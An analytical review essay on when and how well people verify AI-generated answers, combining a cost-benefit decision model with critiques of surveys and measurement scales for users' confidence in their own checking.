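A simple decision model can describe the choice between checking an answer and accepting it unchecked. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates of how often current AI systems are wrong. The model leaves out false alarms, in which a person checks a right answer and wrongly rejects it, and assumes that correcting an error takes no effort once it is found.

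Suppose an AI answer has a 0.10 chance of being wrong, acting on a wrong answer costs 100, and checking costs 4. The expected losses are:

- Without checking: 0.10 × 100 = 10
- With checking: 4 + 0.10 × (1 − a) × 100

Here a is the real chance that the user's check would catch an error. She doesn't know a and has to decide using b, the chance she believes she has. Checking seems worthwhile to her if

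0.10 × b × 100 > 4,

which means that b must exceed 0.4.

A user who thinks she would catch 30% of errors, but would actually catch 70%, skips the check. Her expected loss is 10, when checking would have reduced it to 7. A user who thinks she would catch 90%, but would actually catch only 20%, checks the answer. Her expected loss is 12, when it would have been 10 if she had accepted the answer unchecked. The table gives all four combinations.

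| Believed chance of catching an error | Real chance | Decision | Expected loss | Expected loss from the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.9) | High (0.7) | Checks | 7 | 10 |
| High (0.9) | Low (0.2) | Checks | 12 | 10 |
| Low (0.3) | High (0.7) | Skips | 10 | 7 |
| Low (0.3) | Low (0.2) | Skips | 10 | 12 |

Encouragement should help people who check well but doubt themselves, cutting their loss by 3, and harm doubters who check badly, raising their loss by 2. A campaign telling everyone that they can spot AI errors would therefore do more good than harm only if more than 40 percent of the doubters checked well. Training in how to check should instead help confident people who check badly, cutting their loss from 12 to 7 if it raises their real chance to 0.7. It should do nothing for people who still doubt themselves, because they won't use the skill.

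Raising people's confidence without improving their ability to check could help tell the two versions of the bottleneck claim apart. If lack of confidence is the limit, people should check more and accept fewer errors. If lack of skill is the limit, the extra checks should catch few errors, and people should accept fewer errors only once they learn to check better.

Counting only accepted errors could mislead a researcher. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, people who skip the check accept all 100 errors, while a confident but poor checker accepts 80. The checker looks more careful and accepts fewer errors, but in this example her checks take twice as much effort as they save.

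The effect of belief also depends on the stakes. The user who believes 0.9 and the user who believes 0.3 behave differently only if the loss from a wrong answer is between about 44 and 133. Neither checks when the loss is smaller, and both check when it is larger. A survey that averages over trivial and serious uses of AI could therefore show only a weak link between confidence and checking, even if the belief version were true.

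If the AI's error rate falls to 0.02, checking is never worthwhile at these values. Accepting the answer has an expected loss of 2, while even a perfect check has a loss of 4. But the user has to know that the rate is this low. By a standard formula that Lijo uses, she would need 74 checked answers in a row without an error to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.04, where a perfect check breaks even. If the rate is 0.02, she has only about a 22 percent chance of such a run. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) also supports occasional checks of very accurate systems, because they keep users' trust calibrated even when the checks find few errors.

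### What the simple model leaves out

False alarms can remove much of the benefit of checking, because most answers are right. Suppose 90 percent of answers are right, the user wrongly rejects one in ten of those, and each such mistake carries a loss of 20. This adds 0.9 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.8 to the loss from checking, and she must now catch 58 percent of errors for checking to be worthwhile. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) therefore recommends testing people on planted errors mixed with clean cases and calculating d′ from both. In its example, d′ has a standard error of about 0.25 with 100 cases of each kind, so a test would need many cases to detect small differences in ability.

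People can also check for longer or shorter. Lijo treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error rises with the time spent. If t is the average number of minutes it takes a worker to find an error, p is the AI's error rate and D is the number of minutes she saves by catching an error before it causes trouble, her best checking time is

t × ln(p × D ÷ t),

or zero if p × D is less than t. Lijo assumes that workers know their own t, but the formula also shows what happens if they don't. Take an error rate of 0.10 and a saving of 590 minutes, the figure in Lijo's example. A worker who correctly thinks she needs 5 minutes to find an error checks for about 12 minutes. If she wrongly thinks she needs 20 minutes, she checks for about 22, and if she thinks she needs an hour, she doesn't check at all.

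On this account, moderate self-doubt makes people check more, and only severe doubt makes them give up. The usual bottleneck claim covers only giving up. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey response that fits that claim poorly. The respondent always looked things up when unsure, but might not when confident they could judge the information's accuracy. Comparing an answer with one's own knowledge is also a quick check, so a researcher who counts only web searches would record the most capable people as not checking.

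### The cost of checking

In the simple model, a person's belief in her ability is only one factor in whether she checks. She may also skip a check because it takes too much effort. A programmer may be certain that she could find any bug in 500 lines of generated code in an afternoon, and still not want to spend the afternoon on it. Lijo cites a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues as experimental evidence that people weigh the effort of checking against the stakes.

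Fok and Weld argue that AI assistance is useful when people can easily verify the answer. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, retell Fok and Weld's example of an AI that says whether there is a path through a maze. If it only answers "yes", the user has to solve the maze to check. If it also draws the path, she can just follow the line. In the simple model, a user checks only if her belief is high enough, and halving the cost of checking from 4 to 2 lowers that threshold from 0.4 to 0.2. The able user whose belief is 0.3 now checks, and her expected loss falls from 10 to 5, though her confidence has not changed.

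The drawn path probably also makes her more confident that she can check, so more checking in such an experiment would fit both explanations. Researchers could vary only the time checking takes by adding a delay before a cited source opens. If people check less as the delay grows, while their ratings of their own checking ability stay the same, that would support the explanation based on time and effort. To test the explanation based on confidence, researchers could falsely tell people who can check well that they missed errors in a practice round, while keeping the time and effort of checking the same. If those people then checked less, that would support the confidence explanation.

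### Motivation and time

People may also not check because they don't care enough about the answer or have no time. Kelley and colleagues surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025, and 890 gave a usable answer to an open question about whether, why and how they checked AI results. About a quarter of these said they checked rarely or not at all. Their reasons included using AI only for unimportant things, trusting it, wanting to be quick and, in one case, "laziness". The reported reasons do not include doubt about their own ability to check. This is only mild evidence against the belief version, because people may not volunteer such a doubt. When asked what else they would like to know about AI mistakes, some respondents wanted to know how to check.

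The person who skips a check often bears only part of the cost of an error. Say a wrong figure in a report would cost a company 100, and the employee who copied it expects to bear only 20 of that. If the figure has a 10% chance of being wrong, accepting it unchecked costs her 2 on average, while checking costs her 4. She won't check, however good she is at it. Catalini and colleagues expect the same of firms, which could profit from using unverified AI while others bear part of the risk.

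A bonus for correct final answers could show whether low motivation or low confidence keeps people from checking. If the bonus raises what a user loses by accepting a wrong answer from 30 to 60, then in the simple model a user whose confidence in their own checking is 0.9 starts to check, while one whose confidence is 0.3 still doesn't. If low motivation is the obstacle, both should start checking, and giving them more time should have a similar effect on both.

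### Confidence in the AI

In the simple model, confidence in the AI is enough to stop a user from checking. If she believes the error rate is 0.02, she skips every check, even if the real rate is 0.10 and she would catch 70 percent of the errors. Older automation research supports this explanation. Operators in Lee's research monitored controllers more often when they distrusted them, and in the studies Patton reviewed, people who trusted automation more looked at it less. The average correlation was moderate (−0.31), with trust accounting for about a tenth of the variation in how much people looked.

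Misplaced confidence in the AI can look like efficiency. In Lijo's example, a worker who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes per task, but the errors she misses leave her or others 33.5 minutes worse off overall. A worker who thinks it errs ten times as often as it does loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo suggests that overconfidence in the AI might explain an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which consultants using AI on a task it handled badly were faster than those without it but 19 percentage points less likely to be right. The consultants may also have checked little because they had little at stake, and the published data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

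An experimenter could separate the effect of confidence in the AI from that of confidence in one's own checking by telling participants different error rates for the same task. If people check less when they hear a lower rate, and their belief in their own ability hasn't changed, confidence in the AI is the better explanation. Lijo tried this with an AI model as the reviewer. When the prompt gave an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs rather than none. The prompt also stated the costs, and Lijo notes that the result is not direct evidence about people.

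Poor checking ability can produce confidence in the AI. If an AI is wrong 10 percent of the time and a user catches 20 percent of its errors, she finds only two errors in every 100 answers she checks. If she takes this for the real error rate, she will decide that checking isn't worth it and stop. If asked why, she would say the AI is nearly always right. A researcher could test this by showing her the eight errors she missed. Her confidence in the AI should then fall, but she would also learn that she is a poor checker, so she might still not go back to checking.

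## How confidence in checking is measured

Researchers can ask people how many AI errors they believe they would catch, but finding out how many they would actually catch requires a test. In many studies researchers only ask, and their questions differ so much that two papers about "confidence" may concern different beliefs.

### Questions about one task or one answer

Lee and colleagues came close to measuring verification self-efficacy when they asked respondents how confident they were about evaluating AI output. Respondents gave a separate rating for each task they described, from 1 ("not at all confident") to 5 ("extremely confident"), so someone could give a 5 for a letter and a 2 for a market analysis.

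"Evaluating" output in this question can mean judging its tone or usefulness as well as its correctness, and 77 of the 319 respondents described applying subjective standards of this kind. A job seeker may be sure that a cover letter sounds right without being able to check what it says about the employer. The question also asks about confidence "in the course of your normal work", so a low rating could reflect tight deadlines rather than a lack of skill. Lee and colleagues measured confidence in evaluation with only this question, so nobody can test whether people answer it consistently with other questions about the same belief. For general trust in AI and the habit of reflecting on one's work, they used established scales with several items.

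Akgun and Toker asked 891 students in the United States and Türkiye the same three confidence questions, but about working with generative AI in general. They used factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people answer in similar ways, and found a single factor. They concluded that people asked about working with AI in general don't separate confidence in themselves, in the AI and in their own judgment of its output.

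The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it seems. Three questions are too few for this kind of analysis to find more than one factor. The published results also imply correlations of only about 0.26 to 0.43 between the questions, and the common factor accounts for about a fifth of the variation in answers to the question about evaluating output. Students who were confident in the AI were therefore only slightly more likely to be confident in judging its output. Akgun and Toker may still be right that people distinguish the three beliefs better when they have a particular task in mind, but showing this would require a study that used both wordings with the same people.

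The paired questions in *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* are about a particular solution. The 23 participants considered four mathematical problems, from "What is 20% of 150?" to planning production for the highest profit. For each, they reported whether they thought ChatGPT's solution was correct and whether they could prove it. Proof is a strict standard that suits a percentage, but the woman with the painkiller can check a reply against the leaflet without a proof.

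The paired questions are a good idea, but the results don't show that people believed solutions they couldn't verify. The paper reports that 88.2 percent believed the solution to the probability problem and 71.4 percent could prove it, and it interprets the difference as a gap between belief and the ability to verify. These percentages may be 15 out of 17 people and 15 out of 21. If so, the same number of people believed the solution as could prove it, and the percentages differ only because four more people answered the second question.

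A researcher can also ask for a new rating with every answer. Asking "Could you tell whether this is right?" before the person checks measures verification self-efficacy for that case, while asking "How sure are you that this is right?" afterwards measures confidence in the verdict. For example, someone may expect a medical answer to be hard to check, then become certain of it after reading the leaflet. Researchers also need the second kind of rating to calculate expected calibration error. However, having to rate every answer may lead people to check more than they would at home.

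### Broader scales

Wang and Chuang, in *Artificial intelligence self-efficacy* (2023), developed a 22-item scale for people's belief in their ability to use and interact with AI. They report that it is reliable and passed several tests of validity (whether a scale measures what it is supposed to). In one test, people with higher scores also reported more motivated learning behaviour. This supports using the scale to study who takes to AI readily, but someone can be very comfortable with a chatbot and still miss its mistakes.

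AI literacy questionnaires usually cover several abilities, sometimes including evaluation. In *Incoming Engineering Students’ GenAI Literacy* (Das, Thompson and Bego, 2026), students rated statements about their awareness, use and evaluation of AI and about ethics. One evaluation statement was that, once they had spent some time with an AI tool, they could judge what it does well and where it falls short. A student could agree because she knows that chatbots invent citations, but still be unable to tell which citations in an answer are invented.

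Some scales are narrower and cover a single activity. In *Self-efficacy in AI-assisted L2 academic writing*, Yao and Fan developed one for people who write academic texts in a second language with AI, because older writing-confidence scales predate such tools. But checking is only a small part of writing with AI.

The validated scale most closely related to checking AI answers measures a habit of thought rather than a belief about one's ability. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) reports that people who scored higher on its scale checked AI answers more often and in more varied ways. They also judged more accurately what was true in a fact-checking task that used ChatGPT. Few questionnaires in this field have been shown to predict how well people separate true from false. But a person can think critically about AI and still have little confidence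 in her ability to check it, so the scale can't be used to measure verification self-efficacy.

There seems to be no established, validated scale for people's confidence in their ability to check AI answers, and no well-known AI version of the scales for confidence in fact-checking. Either may exist without being widely used. For now, researchers choose among instruments that measure related concepts.

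| Instrument | What people rate or answer | Items | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, confidence in evaluation | Evaluating AI output for one described task | 1 | Needs several items |
| Akgun and Toker, collaboration confidence | Themselves, the AI and their judgment of its output, in general | 3 | 0.62 |
| Das and colleagues, evaluation statements | Judging AI tools | 3 | 0.76 |
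| Das and colleagues, knowledge test | Facts about generative AI and its sensible use | 11 | 0.53 |
| Rehman, trust calibration | Whether their own trust fits the system | 3 | 0.86 |

Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer a set of items. It usually lies between 0 and 1, and researchers conventionally want at least 0.7. A high value means that the items measure something in common, but it doesn't show what that is.

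### Writing questions on Bandura's advice

In a guide published in 2006, Bandura advised researchers to ask what people can do rather than what they will do, because "will" expresses an intention. Someone may be able to check an AI answer but have no plan to do so. He also advised that each scale cover one field of activity and include obstacles that range from slight to severe. If every item is easy, nearly everyone scores close to the top, and the researcher can't distinguish people with some confidence from people with a lot. A single question can't cover that range of difficulty, however well it is worded.

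Bandura recommended ratings from 0 ("cannot do at all") to 100 ("highly certain can do"). Imperial College London recommends five response options for questionnaires that evaluate changes in education. It warns that finer differences may mean little in a small group, or when many things besides the change under study could affect the score.

The following items apply Bandura's advice to checking answers about medicines. They are an unvalidated illustration, and the ratings are from an imaginary respondent. Each item completes the same question: "A chatbot has told you whether you can take two medicines together. How certain are you that you can tell whether it is right if..."

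| Item | Rating (0–100) |
|---|---|
| the answer links to an official leaflet that settles the point in one sentence? | 95 |
| the answer has no link, but you have the leaflets for both medicines? | 80 |
| you have the leaflets, but they use medical terms you don't know? | 55 |
| two official websites give different advice? | 35 |
| everything in the answer is true, but it may leave out a warning that applies to you? | 20 |
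| you have two minutes and no source except the chatbot? | 15 |

Her average is 50. Another respondent could reach the same average by answering 50 to every item, and both would probably give the same answer to a general question. The separate ratings show that the first respondent trusts herself to look something up but not to notice an omission, so a trainer would know where to start. A researcher could test how far her confidence extends beyond medicine, which Bandura called its generality, by asking about the same obstacles with a question about tax.

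Before using such a scale, a researcher would have to test it on a large group to confirm that people find the later items harder. She should also ask the same people again after a few weeks to see whether their ratings are stable. Most importantly, she would have to find out whether people who rate themselves highly catch more errors.

A confidence rating of 80 measures how certain a person is that she can do a task, so it can't be read as a prediction that she will catch 80 percent of errors. An answer of "very confident" on a five-point scale is even harder to convert into a number of errors. To compare belief with performance, a researcher should ask for a forecast in the same units as the test, such as "Of ten wrong answers like these, how many would you catch?"

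### Comparing a forecast with a test

In an invented example, a user predicts that she would catch nine out of ten wrong answers. A researcher then shows her 20 answers, ten of them wrong, and asks her to flag the wrong ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 flawed answers | 6 | 4 |
| 10 sound answers | 2 | 8 |

Her scores are:

- Hit rate = 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6
- False alarm rate = 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2
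- d′ = z(0.6) − z(0.2) = 0.25 − (−0.84) ≈ 1.1

Here d′ measures discrimination as before, but uses the answers she rejects instead of those she accepts. If she had caught all ten flaws, the formula would give an infinite value, so researchers often add 0.5 to each of the four counts before calculating d′.

Her forecast was 0.9 and her hit rate was 0.6, so she overestimated herself by 30 percentage points. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap, because someone who catches 90 percent of such flaws would catch six or fewer out of ten only about 1 percent of the time. But the size of her error is very uncertain because she saw only ten flawed answers. Her true hit rate could plausibly lie between about 31 and 83 percent, and d′ has a standard error of about 0.6. A test this short can reveal gross overconfidence in one person, but it can't rank people of similar ability.

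The hit rate also depends on how readily a person flags answers. A second user flags eight of the flawed answers and four of the sound ones. Her d′ is also about 1.1, so she is no better than the first at telling flawed answers from sound ones. If she too had forecast that she would catch nine out of ten flawed answers, she would be off by just 10 points, and would look like the better judge of her own ability only because she flags answers more readily.

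A researcher should therefore also ask, "Of ten right answers, how many would you wrongly flag?" If the first user says one, her two forecasts together imply a d′ of about 2.6, more than twice the value she achieved. With both forecasts, the researcher can compare her predicted and actual ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and not only her readiness to object.

A test in which half the answers are flawed also differs from most ordinary use. A participant who suspects that errors were planted will search harder than she would at home, so the test may overstate how many errors she normally catches. If only one answer in ten is flawed, she behaves more naturally, but the researcher needs 100 answers to include ten flawed ones.

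### Self-ratings and test results

In the first week of the autumn 2025 term at the University of Louisville, Das and colleagues gave 212 new engineering students 11 multiple-choice questions about generative AI and asked them to rate ten statements about their own abilities from 1 to 7. The correlation between test score and self-rating was 0.07, which was not statistically significant. For the statements about evaluation, it was 0.01.

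The correlation may be weak partly because the test was unreliable (alpha = 0.53), and random error in measures lowers the observed correlation between them. A standard correction for this raises the overall correlation only to about 0.11, though a true value of around 0.3 is still possible given the sample size. Self-ratings were at best a poor guide to what these students knew.

The study doesn't show that the students were overconfident. They averaged 0.58 on the test and 0.64 on the ratings, but the first figure is a share of correct answers and the second is a position on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so the difference between them doesn't measure overconfidence.

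The students also did not check any AI answers. One question asked how a student should approach information that an AI provides for an assignment. A student can easily choose the option that sounds most careful without having the skill to follow it. Das and colleagues took their questions from a longer test, and they cite work by Jin and colleagues in which scores on that test predicted how well students did on tasks with generative AI better than self-ratings did. This gives some reason to think that the knowledge matters in practice, but a direct test of checking would be more convincing.

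Students with more experience of AI were more confident but scored slightly lower on the knowledge test. The 101 students who reported at least moderate experience averaged 0.67 on the evaluation statements, compared with 0.54 for the rest. On the test they averaged 0.55, compared with 0.60, a difference of about half a question. Das and colleagues suggest that frequent use may build confidence without building understanding, which would make sense if users rarely discover the errors they miss. But they surveyed the students only once, so it is equally possible that students who knew less about AI's limits had chosen to use it more.

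*On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* reports a far larger mismatch, but the figure is unreliable. On the production problem, 93.8 percent believed ChatGPT's solution and 13.0 percent of participants answered correctly, a gap of 80.8 percentage points. Elsewhere the paper reports that 11 of 23 answers, or 47.8 percent, were correct, which would reduce the gap to 46 points. The gap also compares different groups, because the paper counts belief only among people who consulted ChatGPT and correct answers among everyone who attempted the problem.

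### Why feeling well calibrated is not calibration

Some surveys ask people to judge their own trust calibration. Rehman asked 342 AI users in South Korea to think of one AI system they had used, then rate three statements about whether their trust matched the system's performance and whether they could judge when to trust it.

These ratings can't measure actual calibration because they leave out how reliable the system is. Two people might each expect a chatbot to be right about tax 80 percent of the time and strongly agree that their trust matches its performance. If one uses a chatbot that is right 80 percent of the time and the other uses one that is right half the time, they give the same questionnaire answers, but only the first is well calibrated. Rehman didn't record which kind of system each participant had in mind, so other researchers can't add the reliability figures later.

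People also have little reason to report that their trust is wrong. Someone who thought she trusted a chatbot too much would probably start to trust it less, and would then feel that her trust was about right. We would therefore expect most people to agree that their trust is well calibrated, whether or not it is.

In Rehman's data, people who trusted their system more also rated their own calibration higher, with a correlation of 0.631. Those with the most trust might have been the best calibrated if most people trusted AI too little, but they were probably the worst calibrated if most people trusted it too much, and the scale would then rank people in reverse. Rehman notes that people who trust a system may feel confident in their trust even when it is excessive. The three statements have the highest alpha in the table of instruments, 0.86, so people answered them consistently, but they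 may have been reporting how much they liked the system.

### How often people check and how well

Researchers can avoid self-ratings by recording what people do, for example by logging which sources they open, what they search for and how long they spend on an answer. This is better than relying on memory, particularly when people may give the answer that makes them look good. Akgun and Toker asked students whether they had ever thought critically while using AI on an assignment, for instance by assessing the reliability of its output. They asked students who said "yes" to explain how, and excluded 26 people from the analysis, including any who said yes but couldn't describe a real tactic. Even so, a student who had checked once and one who checks every day would both answer "yes".

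Logs are also hard to interpret. A pharmacist who knows the right dose may reject a wrong one in three seconds, and a reader who doesn't check may accept it just as quickly. A long visit to a source may mean careful reading, confusion or an interruption. Researchers can't treat more time or more clicks as better checking unless they also know what the person concluded.

Wei and Shang therefore separate whether a person starts a check, how well she carries it out and whether it succeeds. They judge the quality of a check by four features:

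- whether the source is independent of the AI's answer
- whether the source is competent on the subject
- how many of the answer's claims the check covers
- whether other evidence supports the conclusion

By this standard, a person who asks the same chatbot "Are you sure?" three times and then opens two blogs that copy from each other has checked poorly, despite making five checks. Someone who only reads the warnings in the official leaflet has checked well, but a count of checks would rank that person lower. Wei and Shang point out that the same model may just repeat an unsupported claim when asked to reconsider it. They recommend lateral reading, which means looking at what independent sources say about a page before relying on it.

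A thorough search can fail because the evidence is missing, and a careless one can find the right answer by luck. When researchers use expert ratings to score success, Wei and Shang advise them to report how much the experts agree.

In a small study in late 2023, 15 students thought aloud while they worked on two academic tasks with answers from GPT-3.5 that contained plausible falsehoods. Seven failed the first task even though they had questioned the model again or compared its answer with other sources. With so few students, the true failure rate for that task could be anywhere from about 25 to 70 percent, and GPT-3.5 is now an old model. But the study shows that people can check an answer and still keep the error.

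Recording both the check and its outcome also shows where errors get through. The user who caught six of ten flaws might have checked all ten flawed answers and recognised the problem in six, or checked only six and found the flaw in each. Her hit rate is 0.6 in both cases. In the first, she needs to get better at checking, and training in how to read a source could help. In the second, that training would not help, because she needs to choose better which answers to check.

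A person who checks less often isn't necessarily more careless. In another study that Wei and Shang describe, 12 people who knew a lot about AI said they chose what to check based on the stakes, their familiarity with the subject, the effort required and whether they would be held responsible for the result. A researcher could test whether people choose well by comparing the share of flawed answers they check with the share of sound ones. Someone who checks eight of ten flawed answers and two of ten sound ones is using her effort well. Checking all 20 would double her work and might gain her little.

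People may not act on what a successful check tells them. A student may find an error and still hand in the answer because the deadline has arrived. Of the 14 empirical studies that Wei and Shang examined in detail, none measured whether a check had succeeded and then compared the student's decision with an independent judgment of the answer. Wei and Shang recommend experiments that give people answers of known quality, log and grade their checks, and record what they finally accept. If researchers also asked participants at the start to predict how often they would catch errors and how often they would wrongly flag correct answers, they could compare participants' confidence in their checking with both their actual checks and their final decisions.

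## What surveys and records of use show

In Lee and colleagues' survey of 319 knowledge workers, those who felt able to judge an AI's output reported thinking more critically about it. Few other surveys have measured confidence in this ability separately from confidence in the AI.

### Confidence and critical thinking at work

The respondents came from Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and used generative AI at work at least once a week. Nearly all (97 percent) used ChatGPT. Lee and colleagues asked each person for three real examples of using AI: one for creating something, one for finding or working with information, and one for getting advice. Respondents said they had done some critical thinking in 555 of the 936 examples, or 59 percent.

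Lee and colleagues used mixed-effects logistic regression to see which factors were associated with a yes. Logistic regression estimates how the odds of a yes (the chance of yes divided by the chance of no) change with one factor while the others stay the same. Mixed effects give each respondent a personal baseline, because three examples from one person are not independent observations. The model also accounted for the type of task and the respondent's age, gender and occupational exposure to automation.

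| Factor | Coefficient | Odds ratio | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in evaluating the output | 0.31 | 1.36 per scale point | 0.046 |
| Task self-confidence | 0.26 | 1.30 per scale point | 0.026 |
| Confidence in the AI | −0.69 | 0.50 per scale point | below 0.001 |
| Tendency to reflect on one's work | 0.52 | 1.68 per standard deviation | below 0.001 |
| General trust in generative AI | −0.01 | 0.99 per standard deviation | 0.967 |

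The odds ratio is e raised to the power of the coefficient. An odds ratio of 1.36 means that the odds of critical thinking are multiplied by 1.36, not that critical thinking becomes 36 percent more likely. Suppose a worker has a 59 percent chance of answering yes for a task, which is odds of about 1.44. If she were one point more confident in evaluating the output, the odds would be 1.96 and the chance 66 percent. Starting from the same 59 percent, the chance would be 65 percent with one more point of task self-confidence and 42 percent with one more point of confidence in the AI.

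Confidence in the AI therefore had by far the strongest association of the three. A worker would need to be about two points more confident in her own evaluation to offset one extra point of confidence in the AI. The result for evaluation is the least certain. Lee and colleagues corrected their p-values because they tested 98 associations in seven models, and this one was barely significant after the correction. Working back from the corrected p-value suggests that the true odds ratio could be from about 1.1 to 1.7.

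General trust in generative AI had no detectable association with critical thinking. Lee and colleagues suggest that the ratings for each task had already captured whatever general trust would have explained. Someone who generally trusts AI may still distrust it with a tax return, and that distrust is what matters when she does her taxes.

The coefficient for evaluation could mean that the same worker thinks harder about tasks whose output she feels able to judge, or that workers who are confident about judging AI output in general think harder about everything they do with it. Including a personal baseline for each worker doesn't separate these readings unless the model also compares each rating with that person's own average. The difference matters to an employer because the first reading would support giving people work they can judge, while the second would offer little guidance on which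 work to give them.

The survey also measured critical thinking only by what respondents said about their own. Nobody marked the AI's answers as right or wrong or recorded which ones people accepted, so the survey can't show whether confident evaluators made fewer mistakes. A worker who carefully checks a summary but misses an omitted clause still counts as having thought critically. Critical thinking also included more than checking, as 30 respondents described working on their prompts and 45 described changing the style of the output to suit the task. Before answering, everyone had read examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of code, which helped them understand the question but may also have reminded them what a careful user does.

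Lee and colleagues also asked how AI had changed the effort of six mental activities, from recalling facts to evaluating quality. People with more confidence in the AI reported less effort in five of them, especially evaluation. Those with more confidence in their own ability to do the task reported more effort in evaluation and in applying knowledge. Confidence in evaluating the AI's output had no detectable association with effort in any of the six. If people who trust their own judgment check more, they might be expected to report more effort on evaluation, but perhaps skilled evaluators find each check easier, so their total effort stays about the same. The survey data aren't enough to tell, partly because some respondents confused less effort in general with less effort on critical thinking.

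For most examples, respondents said AI had reduced the effort of evaluation too. But they said evaluation took more effort in 16 percent of the examples for which they rated it, compared with 4 or 5 percent for each of the other activities. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to look for relevant laws complained that it invented information to support whatever point he was making, and that checking it by hand took up valuable time.

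### Reasons for not checking

Fifty-eight respondents, or 18 percent of the sample, described obstacles to inspecting AI answers. Seventy-two described trouble improving an answer, sometimes after seeing that it was poor. One programmer kept getting the same wrong fix however he rephrased his request.

More people gave reasons unrelated to ability. Eighty-three mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 55 thought the task too trivial, and 44 lacked time. A sales representative said he had little time to think about the output because he had to meet a daily quota or risk losing his job. Someone who wrote marketing campaigns left the checking to another part of the team. But 116 respondents said fear of bad consequences had made them think critically, including a pharmacist who could have been suspended for an error in a professional document.

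These counts fit the regression fairly well, since confidence in the AI comes up more often than inability to check. They are less useful for comparing the size of each obstacle, because Lee and colleagues asked about difficulties only when a respondent said she had thought critically about the task. Those who said no explained why in their own words, and people more readily write "it was a simple task" than "I wouldn't have known how to check". The belief version of the bottleneck claim describes workers who never try to check because they expect to fail, and those workers are the most likely to be missing from the 58.

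A few respondents said they did not trust themselves to check grammar or compose a legal letter, so they accepted what the AI wrote by default. This is what Lee and Moray's comparison of trust and self-confidence would predict for people with low confidence in their own ability to do a task.

### Belief, proof and accuracy in a small panel

Hümmer and colleagues gave participants a test with right and wrong answers, which Lee and colleagues' survey did not. Over about six months they surveyed students and staff at a German university three times, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each time, participants could consult ChatGPT on the same four mathematical problems: a percentage, a right-angled triangle, a probability question and a production plan to maximise profit. The figures already discussed from *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* come from the third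 wave, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

In the third wave, accuracy fell as the problems got harder, from 95.2 percent on the percentage problem to 81.0 percent on the triangle, 66.7 percent on the probability question and 47.8 percent on the production plan. Overall accuracy changed little over the six months, from 75.0 percent of answers correct in the first wave to 72.3 percent in the third, although the share of participants using AI daily rose from 52.4 to 95.7 percent.

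The table shows what participants believed about the two hardest problems and how many answered them correctly.

| Problem | Wave | Believed the solution | Could prove it | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 | 92.9% | 70.6% | 13 of 20 |
| Probability | 2 | 78.9% | 62.5% | 11 of 20 |
| Probability | 3 | 88.2% | 71.4% | 12 of 18 |
| Production plan | 1 | 63.6% | 66.7% | 10 of 20 |
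| Production plan | 2 | 81.3% | 63.6% | 7 of 15 |
| Production plan | 3 | 93.8% | 80.0% | 11 of 23 |

On the production plan, the gap between belief and accuracy grew from 13.6 to 34.6 and then to 46.0 percentage points, though this paper, too, gives 80.8 for the last gap in one place. Hümmer and colleagues take the results as evidence of a verification bottleneck, and the figures are suggestive. In the third wave, four in five respondents felt able to prove a solution that about half the participants got wrong.

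Accuracy on a maths test falls as the problems get harder, whether or not anyone uses AI. To attribute the drop to poor checking, researchers would need a control group that solved the same problems without ChatGPT, or at least a count of ChatGPT's errors and how many of them participants caught. Hümmer and colleagues marked only participants' submitted answers, so a wrong answer could have come from ChatGPT, from a participant's own arithmetic, or from a participant changing a correct solution they distrusted. They acknowledge that they did not test participants' ability to verify answers, and propose giving people deliberately flawed solutions in future studies.

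The sample was also small and chosen for convenience, from mailing lists, classes and lab activities at one institute. Even in a random sample, 11 correct answers out of 23 would be compatible with a true rate from about 29 to 67 percent. Hümmer and colleagues ran no statistical tests, which is sensible in a pilot study but means readers can't tell whether the growing gap is due to chance. People also joined and left between waves, and the share of women rose from 33 percent in the second wave to 61 percent in the third. Any change in the results may therefore reflect who took part rather than people changing their minds.

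Between the second and third waves of Hümmer and colleagues' study, the share of participants who used AI for difficult problems rose from 52.8 to 73.9 percent, while the share who felt able to check the answers to such problems fell from 91.4 to 68.1 percent. Hümmer and colleagues read this as a warning that dependence on AI may be outpacing people's ability to supervise it. They also mention a more hopeful explanation, that participants had learned how hard checking is. If people had been overconfident, a drop in confidence with no change in ability would be an improvement. The study didn't measure ability, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

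General and specific confidence moved in opposite directions. From the first wave to the third, the share who felt able to check complex problems in general fell from 65.0 to 59.1 percent, while the share who said they could prove the solution to the production plan rose from 66.7 to 80.0 percent. Each wave had only about 20 people, so both changes could be noise. Still, the choice of question could reverse a study's conclusion about the same people.

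### Two surveys of students

The two most recent surveys are much larger, though neither measured confidence in checking the way Lee and colleagues did. Akgun and Toker surveyed 645 students in the United States and 246 in Türkiye. They drew on the psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory of transactive memory, which describes how close partners divide what they remember. One might remember birthdays and the other where the insurance papers are, and each knows what to ask the other. Akgun and Toker treat AI as such a partner and ask what makes people think critically about its contributions.

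In their model, confidence affects critical thinking through a chain. More confident students have more practical experience of AI. Experience goes with two habits, dividing the work sensibly between oneself and the tool, and reworking its output instead of leaving it as it came. Both habits go with critical thinking. Multiplying the coefficients along each route and adding the results gives the indirect association:

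0.140 × (0.636 × 0.230 + 0.367 × 0.175) ≈ 0.03

This was statistically significant but tiny. The direct association between confidence and critical thinking was 0.056 and not significant (p = 0.336). The raw correlation between the two was 0.080, so confidence accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in reported critical thinking.

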